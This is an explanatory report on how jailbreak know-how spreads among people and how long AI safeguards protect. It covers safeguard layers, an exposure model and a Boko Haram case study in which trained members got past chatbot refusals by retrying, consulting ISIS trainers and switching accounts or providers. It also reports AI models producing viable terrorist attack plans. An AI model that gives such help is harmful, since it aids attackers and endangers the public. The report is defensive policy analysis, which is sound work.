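# How jailbreak know-how spreads between people, and how long AI safeguards last

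## AI safeguards, jailbreaks and the ways people pass on know-how

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping with harmful tasks, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Safeguards can be part of the model, the software around it, or the rules about who may hold an account. A jailbreak is a way of using the model that gets past these safeguards, usually by wording or arranging a request in a way the developer did not foresee. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model completely jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

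A jailbreak becomes more dangerous once people other than its finder can use it. Finders can publish, sell or teach their methods. The jihadist group ISIS has reportedly trained commanders of Boko Haram in Nigeria to bypass AI safety filters, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. How long a safeguard protects the public therefore depends on how hard it is to break and how quickly the method for breaking it reaches people who would use it to do harm.

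### The layers of safeguard on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls. Users reach it over the internet, so every request and answer passes through the developer's systems, and the developer can place several safeguards along the way. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual safeguards and their weaknesses.

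The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of declined requests and on ratings from people or other AI systems, until it reliably declines harmful requests. This training changes the model's behavior but leaves its capabilities largely intact. A request the model would decline when stated plainly may succeed in another form, and anyone who can train the model further may undo the refusals with a few dozen harmful examples. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but much of biology and chemistry is useful for both medicine and weapons, and a model can sometimes work out the missing parts from what remains.

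Classifiers are separate AI systems that score each request to the model and each answer from it, and block those that look harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes such monitors as standard for the most advanced systems, though they add cost and delay. A cheaper kind, called a probe, uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. Every classifier needs a cut-off score, and Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a "safety margin", so a user who gets slightly past the cut-off gains nothing dangerous.

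Monitoring works more slowly. Anthropic has paired its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks offline. Stored logs can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and their access to private conversations is also a problem.

The outer layers of safeguards apply to users. A developer can ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, but this barely hinders a user who can open a new one in two minutes. Identity checks, which the industry calls "know your customer" after the banking practice, make it harder to open another account.

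*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines all these layers for a hypothetical developer. The developer also reports the worst users to the authorities, pays outsiders for jailbreaks, buys others on black markets and retrains its models every 24 hours on what it finds. Real deployments look broadly similar but less complete. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed refusal training, real-time classifiers, enforcement against accounts and identifiers that tie requests to users.

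### What a patch changes

A patch is a change to a model or its surrounding systems that stops a known jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By June 12 the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. (It also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could already get elsewhere, was small.)

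The developer altered one layer on its own servers, with no need to change the underlying model, and the change reached every user at once. The same approach can also loosen a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later adjustment that lets many more harmless biology questions through.

Developers cannot enforce these safeguards on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitors, and that the developer cannot patch copies it does not host.

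### Recipes and skill

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. People sometimes disagree about whether a trick counts as a jailbreak. When the well-known hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5's answers on sensitive topics, the company told SecurityWeek that they did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. A headline saying a model was "broken on day one" may therefore describe something quite mild.

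Another distinction, between recipes and skill, matters more for how jailbreak know-how spreads. A recipe is a specific jailbreak that someone can write down and another person can reuse without understanding it. Clymer and colleagues include this property in their definition of a universal jailbreak, which is a procedure, automatic or trivial for a human to carry out, that turns any question into an input the model will answer as if it had no safeguards. Skill is the practised ability to find or adapt jailbreaks.

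The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 episode makes a similar distinction. It has one score for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and another for how much effort and expertise the attacker then needs to turn that "recipe" into a working attack. It also separates expertise with AI models from expertise in the harmful field itself, since someone skilled at jailbreaking may know no chemistry, or the reverse.

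Once the developer blocks a jailbreak recipe, someone who has only that recipe is left with nothing that works. Someone skilled at finding jailbreaks loses a few hours' or weeks' work but can start again, probably with a better idea of where to look.

### What written instructions could not convey

Skill is hard to pass on in writing because much of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice or from a teacher and struggle to put into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. One of the best-known case studies of it is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to copy a new laser.

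In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the device, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The machine was fairly ordinary, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the knowledge. Journal articles, preprints and internal reports were all available by then. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had got one to work that way.

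The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with one that already had a working laser. They visited and telephoned, and visited again after their attempts failed. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer period, for instance as a visiting fellow or a student. People described two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

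Secrecy was part of the problem. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the experts were also unaware of some of what they knew. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. In another case the outcome depended on an electrical property of a transformer that people at the time thought insignificant.

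Most of the British scientists did learn from a short note in *New Scientist* that the laser existed and worked, which was enough to get them started. Collins did not claim that text could never suffice. When he was writing, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings and part numbers, although its first step was to telephone the authors. He also conceded that a new experimental field was an unusually favourable case for his argument, but the laser is not the only example. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat, at least partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

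The comparison with jailbreaks holds for skill but much less for recipes. A laboratory had to rebuild the laser from its own parts, and any small difference could ruin it. Two people using the same hosted model have the same apparatus, so a text that works for one will often work for the other. A beginner can also try again within seconds, while a laser builder might lose months. Jailbreaking is probably easier to learn alone than laser building was. But a recipe leaves out what to do when it stops working, and a teacher who has been through several patches can help with that.

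### Carriers of know-how

A carrier is a means of passing on know-how. The main carriers are manuals, training camps or sessions, visiting instructors, forums and sellers. An emissary is an instructor whom one group sends to teach another. The ratings below are inferences, not measurements, based on how each carrier works and on what Collins saw among the laser builders.

| Carrier | Reach | Speed | Skill conveyed | Visibility to the developer |
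|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Wide, since copies cost nothing | Fast once written | Low: mostly recipes | High if public, low if it circulates privately |
| Training camp or session | Only the people present | Slow | High: practice with correction | Very low |
| Visiting instructor | One group per visit, but pupils can teach others | Slow at first | High, if the instructor has real practice | Very low |
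| Forum | Very wide | Hours or days | Low to moderate: readers can ask questions | High if open, low if closed |
| Seller | Anyone who can pay | Fast | Low: the seller profits by keeping the skill | Moderate: the developer can buy too |

The ways of sharing jailbreak know-how that reach the most people tend to teach the least skill, and they are also the easiest for a developer to monitor. A public recipe may spread to thousands of people and then stop working for nearly all of them. A week of teaching reaches only a handful of people, but the developer can't see any of it until they log in, and monitoring may or may not identify them then.

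Even a public or well-meant disclosure can fail to reach the people who could fix the problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, mostly under strict confidentiality agreements. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, the maker of Grok, with redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. xAI sent only an automated reply.

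### One jailbreak from release to patch

Suppose, to illustrate the timing, that 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. Person-days are the number of people able to use the jailbreak multiplied by the number of days until the next event.

| Day | Event | People able to use it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | An expert finds a jailbreak and begins using it | 1 | 30 |
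| 31 | The expert gives the recipe to nine friends | 10 | 300 |
| 61 | The friends teach ninety more people | 100 | 3,000 |
| 91 | Someone posts the recipe on an open forum | 500 | 1,500 |
| 94 | The developer notices | 500 | 3,500 |
| 101 | The developer's patch takes effect | 0 | 0 |

Discovery time runs from the safeguard's release to the first working jailbreak, which took one day in this case. Detection time runs from the first use of the jailbreak to the developer noticing it, which took 93 days. Repair time runs from then to a working patch, which took seven days.

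Effective lifespan is the time until a stated share of the people who would misuse the model can get past the safeguard. The lifespan here is 61 days for one person in ten and 91 days for half of them, so the share has to be stated. Exposure is the sum of *N* × *d* over the time the jailbreak works, where *N* people can use it for *d* days. Here it comes to 8,330 person-days.

Sixty percent of that exposure falls in the last ten days, after the forum post. The month when only the expert knew the jailbreak contributes less than half of one percent. If the developer had noticed the flaw on day 61 and taken the same week to repair it, exposure would have been 1,030 person-days, about an eighth as much. If the expert had needed a month to find the jailbreak and everything else had followed at the same pace, the safeguard would have lasted a month longer, but exposure would have been the same.

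The zero in the last row is correct only if none of the 500 people knows more than the recipe. If ten of them learned enough to find a replacement, the next round would start with ten people instead of one.

### Why a safeguard can fail on day one and still protect

Clymer and colleagues treat a safeguard as something that costs an attacker time. Say a harmful project needs answers to *r* requests, and a user of an unprotected model would get through *Q* of them a day. The work takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the total time the user spends getting round them. The user's chance of success with safeguards in place then follows from the chance without them:

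*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Suppose a project requires sixty requests to an AI model, at three a day, or twenty days of work. Getting past the model's safeguard might add one day for an expert jailbreaker and a hundred for a beginner. A beginner who is prepared to spend two months on the project will quit before finishing, so the same model's safeguard can stop the beginner on the same day that it fails against the expert.

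Skill affects how long it takes to jailbreak a model. Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed over seven hours to break one well-defended model, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Money also limits who can jailbreak a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for the two strongest of the four models tested.

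A recipe closes the gap without teaching the beginner anything. While it works, it cuts *E*(*r*) from a hundred days to almost nothing. Harm may still come later, because the project itself takes time. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the danger threshold three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, which is enough time for a developer that responds within one month. They call their parameters highly uncertain, and the delay would not help with any harm that a person could complete in a few days.

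Their calculation also assumes a novice who works alone, with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. In a group, only one member needs to be good at jailbreaking. That person can write jailbreak recipes for the others and replace them when the developer blocks them, so a safeguard delays the whole group for about as long as it delays its best jailbreaker.

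## Interviews with former Boko Haram members on AI training

The fullest account of an armed group that relies on a few trained jailbreakers comes from northeast Nigeria. On July 10, 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published "God has helped us, and so will AI", a study by Antonia Juelich, who researches technology and terrorism. She interviewed former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram, who described foreign trainers, paid chatbot subscriptions and small teams that queried AI models for the rest of the group.

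Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s. The conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Boko Haram's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with ISIS, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

### Who spoke to Juelich, and when

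Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. That is about two interviews per person, enough to check whether someone's story had changed. She interviewed former commanders from both factions. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich said that she had worked on the case for almost a decade, and that people still needed a lot of trust before they would open up about AI.

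Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, and her own dates are the most reliable. Press accounts differ. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025, and France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. The earlier dates probably come from confusing the interviews with the period the interviewees were describing. The news agency AFP, in a report eNCA published as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, puts that period at 2023 through 2024, with one former fighter able to speak about 2025. Most of the events therefore happened between six months and three years before the interviews.

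### From ISIS trainers to in-house teams

ISIS operatives began training ISWAP members in around 2023, both in person and online, at several locations. The in-person sessions continued into 2025. One reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. "They assembled the top people in a room," a former commander recalled, and the trainers projected the chatbot onto a big screen. Al Jazeera's account, which the Dominican Republic Post also ran as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), describes trainees gathered around laptops, learning how to question a chatbot and get past its refusals.

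Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reported that the trainers also brought laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. ISIS contacts helped set up accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and they stayed available to answer questions. This support probably mattered as much as the lesson. A fighter in a remote camp needs a device, a connection, an account and a way to pay before he can misuse a chatbot, and lacking any one of these could have stopped a lone beginner before a safeguard did.

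Both factions then set up their own AI units, staffed by engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. ASIS International reports that the units had between five and twenty people, though one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working from a solar-powered room. The units asked AI models questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and managed the accounts with help from ISIS-linked contacts outside Nigeria.

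Unit members also showed senior commanders, gathered around a laptop, how to use the chatbots. By this stage, Boko Haram members were training other members without needing a foreigner present.

Former JAS members said their group's training came through different jihadist contacts, not from ISWAP. Juelich concludes that AI know-how is moving along the same routes that armed groups have long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. The ISIS operatives, who were emissaries, passed on their knowledge through a visit, a group session and remote help after they had left.

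The teams used their AI training throughout their operations. Former members told Juelich that they had asked AI to identify captured military hardware, troubleshoot weapons, suggest changes of tactics during fighting and review attacks afterwards. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and that AI had helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense.

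### How long each step took

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later, a frequent user of an ISIS-run chat server claimed in a post to have put a question to the free version, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Fortune (2025) also reported that militant groups began using AI as soon as programs like ChatGPT became widely accessible. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, followed a pro-ISIS server called TechHaven and dates the first widespread use of AI there to March 2024, when an AI-generated news bulletin appeared after the attack on the Crocus City Hall in Moscow.

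| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| A user of an ISIS chat server reports trying ChatGPT | December 6, 2022 | 6 days |
| ISIS operatives begin training ISWAP | Around 2023 | 1 to 13 months |
| AI use becomes widespread on a pro-ISIS server | March 2024 | About 16 months |
| Both Boko Haram factions have AI units | Probably by the end of 2024 | Up to 25 months |
| A pro-ISIS media group shares a guide to AI tools | April 2025 | About 28 months |
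| Juelich's study appears | July 10, 2026 | 43 months |

The date for the AI units is an inference. Only one interviewee could speak about AI use as late as 2025, so the units must have existed by the end of 2024, unless that person was the one who described them. "Around 2023" is also imprecise, and the lag before training began could be anywhere from a month to just over a year.

Grok gives a tighter limit on how long the factions took to adopt a new product. xAI released Grok in November 2023, so anyone who used it in the group and left by the end of 2024 must have started within about fourteen months of its release, and possibly much sooner.

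The public heard about the training between two and a half and three and a half years after it began, though AI companies or intelligence agencies may have known earlier. Researchers who watched ISIS channels could see the guide of April 2025, but not a session in a camp. Another GNET article, from 2025 or later, described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as emerging "with little sophistication", and its examples for ISWAP were editing videos and written messages. If the interviewees are right, ISWAP commanders had by then been learning for a year or more to use chatbots for weapons and attacks.

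### Who could ask the questions

Both factions kept ordinary fighters away from the tools. Leaders wanted to keep oversight, so they limited access to trusted, trained operators and to certain ranks, according to Small Wars Journal. A lower-ranking fighter with a question passed it up to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who asked the chatbot and sent back the answer. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem.

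A measure of exposure that counts the people able to use a jailbreak understates exposure in such a group. It might count only the twenty people in a unit, although they answer questions for hundreds of fighters who have never opened a chatbot. For an organised group, it makes more sense to count everyone who can get a question to the unit.

Restricted access probably both helps and hurts the developer. Fewer people know the methods, so fewer can leak them to a public forum where the developer would notice. However, a few accounts that ask about explosives every week should be easier to spot than the same questions scattered among hundreds of users. The units made this harder by spreading their work over several accounts and companies, so no single developer saw all of it.

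A unit can also continue after its best jailbreaker dies or defects, because the remaining members still have the laptops, subscriptions and contacts abroad, and presumably some of the skill.

### When a chatbot refused

The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning. Former members described these refusals as manageable. Trained users tried to get round a refusal themselves, asked the outside trainers for help, or switched to a different account or another company's model. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said. A former ISWAP commander said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on."

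This arrangement was much stronger than a written recipe because users could go back to the trainers with questions. After a patch, a user who can contact someone more practised may soon have a replacement jailbreak. The British laser builders in Collins's study similarly telephoned or revisited a working laboratory after a failed attempt.

The trainers may have held repeated sessions because they needed to teach new methods as developers improved their safeguards, or only because they were training one group of commanders after another. The published testimony does not show which explanation is correct, and the difference matters a good deal for estimating how long a patch protects.

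The factions did not need a jailbreak for some of what they wanted, such as help with vehicle repair or logistics, which a chatbot will readily give anyone. The commander who always got an answer may have got some wrong ones, and a fighter in a camp has few ways to tell sound advice from plausible nonsense before trying it.

Juelich did not examine whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards. She wants developers to test their models against trained groups whose members share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. Such groups are harder to defend against than the lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' calculation.

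### The motorcycle jump

ISWAP's attempt to jump motorcycles over trenches shows that much work can remain after a chatbot has answered. The Nigerian military had dug trenches around its bases. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the group turned to AI for ideas after one of these trenches frustrated an assault. A former member told Juelich that fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it.

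Mechanics then altered the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches. dexteringram, a commentator's newsletter, adds that they filled the trenches with broken glass and fire. The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died during the training and eight made the jump. If those were all the riders, about seven in ten died. The former member said the fighters could make the jump the next time they attacked.

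The chatbot could give the steps in minutes, but the riders had to practise to get the balance and timing to land a motorcycle on the far side of a ditch, just as the laser builders had to learn by building. Nobody can tell from this story how many of the deaths came from poor advice and how many from the difficulty of the stunt. Another former fighter told Juelich that "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", but these riders went through deadly trial and error even with the AI's advice.

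Practising a jailbreak is far less demanding than practising a physical task, so the gap between getting advice and being able to carry it out does little to slow the spread of jailbreaking. That gap can still slow whatever the group wants to do with the answers, and it slows harder physical tasks more. In this case the fighters carried on despite the consequences they suffered.

A safeguard would probably not have stopped the request because, as AFP noted, asking how to jump a motorcycle over a trench is not necessarily nefarious. Juelich told AFP that explosives are different, and "that's where safeguards should kick in, and they haven't".

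### How much weight the interviews can bear

One reason for caution is that the interviews rely on memory. People who attended a training session two years ago will probably remember that foreigners came, that there was a projector, and who was in the room, but they are less likely to remember the month or the number of trainees. The order of events, with outside trainers first and in-house units later, is therefore more reliable than any date or headcount.

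Former fighters also have motives to distort their stories. Some may want to interest a researcher or make their old group sound formidable. Saying that the group learned from AI how to make a bomb more powerful also shifts some of the blame away from whoever built it. But someone trying to impress would be unlikely to volunteer that 18 riders died learning a stunt, or that the group lost 60 fighters in a badly planned attack.

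The 27 interviewees may not be representative of Boko Haram. All had left the group, and several of the most detailed accounts of AI come from former commanders, who were more likely to encounter it than ordinary fighters, whom both factions kept away from the tools. The interviews are good evidence that both factions organised AI training and AI teams, but weak evidence of how many commanders used the tools, how often they did so, or what the factions do now.

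The best check on accounts like these is agreement between people with little reason to coordinate, and members of two rival factions described similar training and units. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremist activity online, infiltrated a pro-ISIS technical forum where supporters taught one another to use AI and get around its restrictions, according to the Dominican Republic Post. The forum is independent evidence that ISIS supporters teach each other jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that a particular session took place in a particular camp. Confirming that would require seized laptops or the AI companies' own records.

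The evidence is weakest on how much AI improved the group's attacks. Juelich did not measure the improvement and, according to HSToday, does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but they could not know how those attacks would have gone without AI. The group also had experienced bomb-makers, foreign advisers and the internet, which may have contributed to these improvements.

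ASIS International reads the testimony as evidence of uplift. It quotes the study's claim that parallel improvements in recruitment, intelligence gathering and buying drone parts "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have made possible. That claim compares several improvements with one, but measuring uplift requires comparing a group that has AI with one that lacks it.

Attack figures do not settle whether AI helped ISWAP carry out more attacks. The group's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, but most of the AI use that the interviewees described took place in 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 count was still low. New skills may have taken a year to show results. Attack counts also depend on where the army is, how much money the group has and whether the factions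 are fighting each other.

### Whether ISIS trained its other affiliates

Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates. She reasons that ISIS spreads technical capabilities across its provinces and runs them "like an integrated global network" (quoted by ASIS International).

This is plausible, because operatives who have already prepared a course, bought equipment and learned which methods work can repeat it elsewhere for little more than the cost and danger of travel, most of which an online session removes. Other parts of the movement have also shown interest in AI. Another ISIS affiliate's publication ranked mainstream AI models and steered readers toward privacy-focused tools for "sensitive queries", Newser reports. Avi Jager of the AI security firm Alice saw this guidance as a shift from earlier jihadist scepticism about high-tech tools to an explicit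 embrace of AI under tightly defined conditions. The guide that GNET found in April 2025, from the pro-ISIS outlet Qimam Electronic Foundation, covered AI tools and their privacy and security risks.

But a magazine or an online guide spreads know-how much less effectively than a visitor who brings laptops and answers questions for months afterwards. These publications are evidence that other affiliates want to use AI, and perhaps that they have some instructions for it, but not that anyone trained them in person. ISWAP was also an unusually good candidate for a visit, because it is a key part of the ISIS network and controls territory where dozens of leaders can meet in one room. An affiliate in hiding might have had to settle for online lessons.

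All of Juelich's interviewees came from Boko Haram, so they could say little about courses elsewhere. At least one other ISIS affiliate probably received some training from ISIS, but it is much less certain that most did, or that their training matched what ISWAP got. JAS also reported training, which shows that the know-how was spreading outside ISWAP's link to ISIS. ISIS affiliates may therefore not be the right set of groups to worry about.

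### Replies from AI companies and other researchers

AI companies told *The New York Times* on the day of publication that their safety measures had improved significantly since the period the study covered. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said its policies prohibit terrorist activity and its systems are designed to refuse requests about building weapons. It can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Anthropic pointed to automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and its spokesperson said that "no single company can counter these threats alone."

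The companies have a point about timing, since the interviewees mostly described models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. But later tests give little reason to think the problem has gone away. ASIS International reports that when Tech Against Terrorism tried prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, AI models refused only 57 percent of the time. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18, 2026, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

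Account bans are a weak defense against the factions' AI units, which, according to the former members, had contacts abroad who helped with their accounts. The newspaper quotes neither company on whether it noticed these accounts at the time. It is unknown whether any developer detected the group or, if one did, how long that took.

The units also used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner. A group that can switch freely may respond to a patch in one product by taking its questions to another, so a safeguard protects only as long as every other model good enough for the task is also protected.

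Other researchers mostly accept that the training happened but disagree about how much it changes. Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), meaning it makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* warns that many claims in this field rest on speculative worst cases, and expects a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. Juelich's evidence fits that description fairly well, since the factions used AI for conventional weapons and tactics. She is more worried about where this leads, because some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

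Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the study reinforced her own finding that terrorist groups use AI mainly for practical help, such as surveillance and choosing targets. She said such research is "not perfect" on its own but becomes more valuable alongside other intelligence. Hersman has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearance and representatives of AI companies could share what they know. It could compare a former commander's description of a training session with the companies' records from the same months, and check whether anyone could have noticed the fighters' user accounts before the fighters described them.

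## Case histories of camps, manuals and travelling instructors

Militant groups have long used written manuals, training camps and visiting instructors to teach one another to shoot, build bombs and avoid the police, and researchers have had decades to study the results. Because these cases involve weapons, they are an imperfect guide to jailbreaks, but they are the best record available of how well each method conveys skill and how long that takes.

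The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, produced two of the most detailed studies. For *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), Brian Jackson and his colleagues examined how five groups learned: the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, Hizballah in Lebanon, the Southeast Asian jihadist group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the radical environmentalists of the Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front. They read the published work on each group and interviewed police, intelligence officers and academics with direct knowledge of it. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (2007) covers exchanges among 11 groups in Mindanao in the southern Philippines, the West Bank and Gaza, and southwest Colombia.

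Jackson's team chose the five groups for their reputation for innovation, so they probably learned better than most. Many militant groups carry out a few crude attacks and then disappear. The failures in the 2005 study are more significant because even groups that were good at learning had them.

### What books, money and weapons could not supply

Early in its campaign, the Provisional IRA wanted a weapon that could reach fortified bases, and it reportedly took its first mortar designs from military reference books. Some of the shells flew off course and exploded near homes and schools. Others did not explode, or exploded in the tube and killed the people firing them. The group's engineers spent years studying the failures and changing the original designs, and in 1991 the IRA fired mortars at the prime minister's residence in Downing Street.

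Instructors who knew a weapon well did not always understand the circumstances of the people they were teaching. In the late 1990s Iran and Syria gave Hizballah antitank missiles and trained its fighters to use them. The training followed the methods of regular armies, whose large units can defend a position after firing from it. A small Hizballah team that did the same risked being destroyed in the counterattack, so the fighters had to work out their own methods before the missiles were much use to them. A jailbreak instructor could fail for a similar reason if he had practised with a fast connection and several paid accounts and his pupils had neither.

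Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a large collection of scientific papers, but it lacked the right person for its biological weapons project. It tried to teach itself and largely failed. RAND's researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the cult had extensive contacts in Russia and could have looked there for experienced weapons scientists. Its chemical weapons did more damage. According to James Forest, in *Terrorist Training Centers Around the World*, a gifted chemist led the laboratory that made the cult's nerve agent, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed twelve people and injured more than 5,500.

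Jackson's team use the term "absorptive capacity" for a group's ability to take in new knowledge, which depends mostly on what its members already know. Forest gives the example of the IRA, many of whose members improved their bomb-making with skills they had learned in civilian jobs as electricians and pinball machine repairers. The engineers and bomb-makers in Boko Haram's AI units gave those units a similar advantage in understanding the AI's answers, though probably not in getting past its refusals.

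The environmentalists avoided the problem by choosing easy tasks. They had no leaders to organise training, and many newcomers had no experience of violence. Their online manuals were enough because they left out anything that needed a teacher and described vandalism, arson and other simple attacks that a reader could carry out with very little practice.

The 2005 study also describes a fairly close analogue of a patch. When Hizballah's enemies learned to jam its radio detonators, the group got better ones from its state sponsors. The IRA faced the same problem without such a supplier and had to adapt the technology itself. Jackson's team note that outside supply left Hizballah free to spend its effort on learning other things, but the IRA kept engineers who could respond to the next countermeasure without outside help. Someone planning a jailbreak patch would want to know whether a group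 depends on a supplier, because cutting that contact could leave the group unable to get around the patch.

Passing on skills also put the IRA's members at risk. To protect itself from informers, the group reorganised into small cells that were meant to have little contact with one another. The change remained incomplete because members still had to meet to pass on some kinds of knowledge. One unit in South Armagh, whose members worked together for many years, made fewer mistakes and had fewer arrests than the IRA's other brigades, and it often introduced new weapons to the rest of the organisation.

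Across the five cases, Jackson's team saw a divide between groups that had a safe place to experiment and groups that did not. A jailbreaker needs much less of a refuge, usually just a room, an internet connection and an account the developer has not closed.

### Manuals and the skill they leave out

The political scientist Michael Kenney has made the best-known argument that terrorism is hard to learn from documents. For *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he spent five months studying Islamist militancy in Britain and Spain. He interviewed militants, former militants and dozens of officials from agencies including the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and the Spanish Civil Guard, and read criminal trial records.

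Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) challenges the conventional wisdom that militants could train for attacks online, without camps or practical experience. It distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, using terms from ancient Greek. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge, which a writer can break down into "small, explicit, logical steps". *Mētis* is practical knowledge that comes from experience, such as knowing when to depart from the plan. Manuals can convey techne well enough, but so can a camp instructor who dictates the steps to a class, so attending a camp does not by itself give anyone mētis. People gain it by doing the task, preferably many times and in conditions like those they will face.

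Personal instruction from experienced people probably improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it, as two groups of bombers in London showed in July 2005. On July 7 four men, two of whom had spent part of the previous winter in Pakistan, killed 52 people. On July 21 a second group tried to repeat the attack, but its bombs failed to explode properly, although its leader had also been in Pakistan that winter.

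In *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008), the Norwegian researcher Anne Stenersen examined what training material jihadist websites carried, who produced it and why. She found a vast amount of it but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train anyone through it. She concluded that the internet served as a "resource bank" rather than an organised camp, and that the sympathisers who stocked and used it had mostly radicalised themselves.

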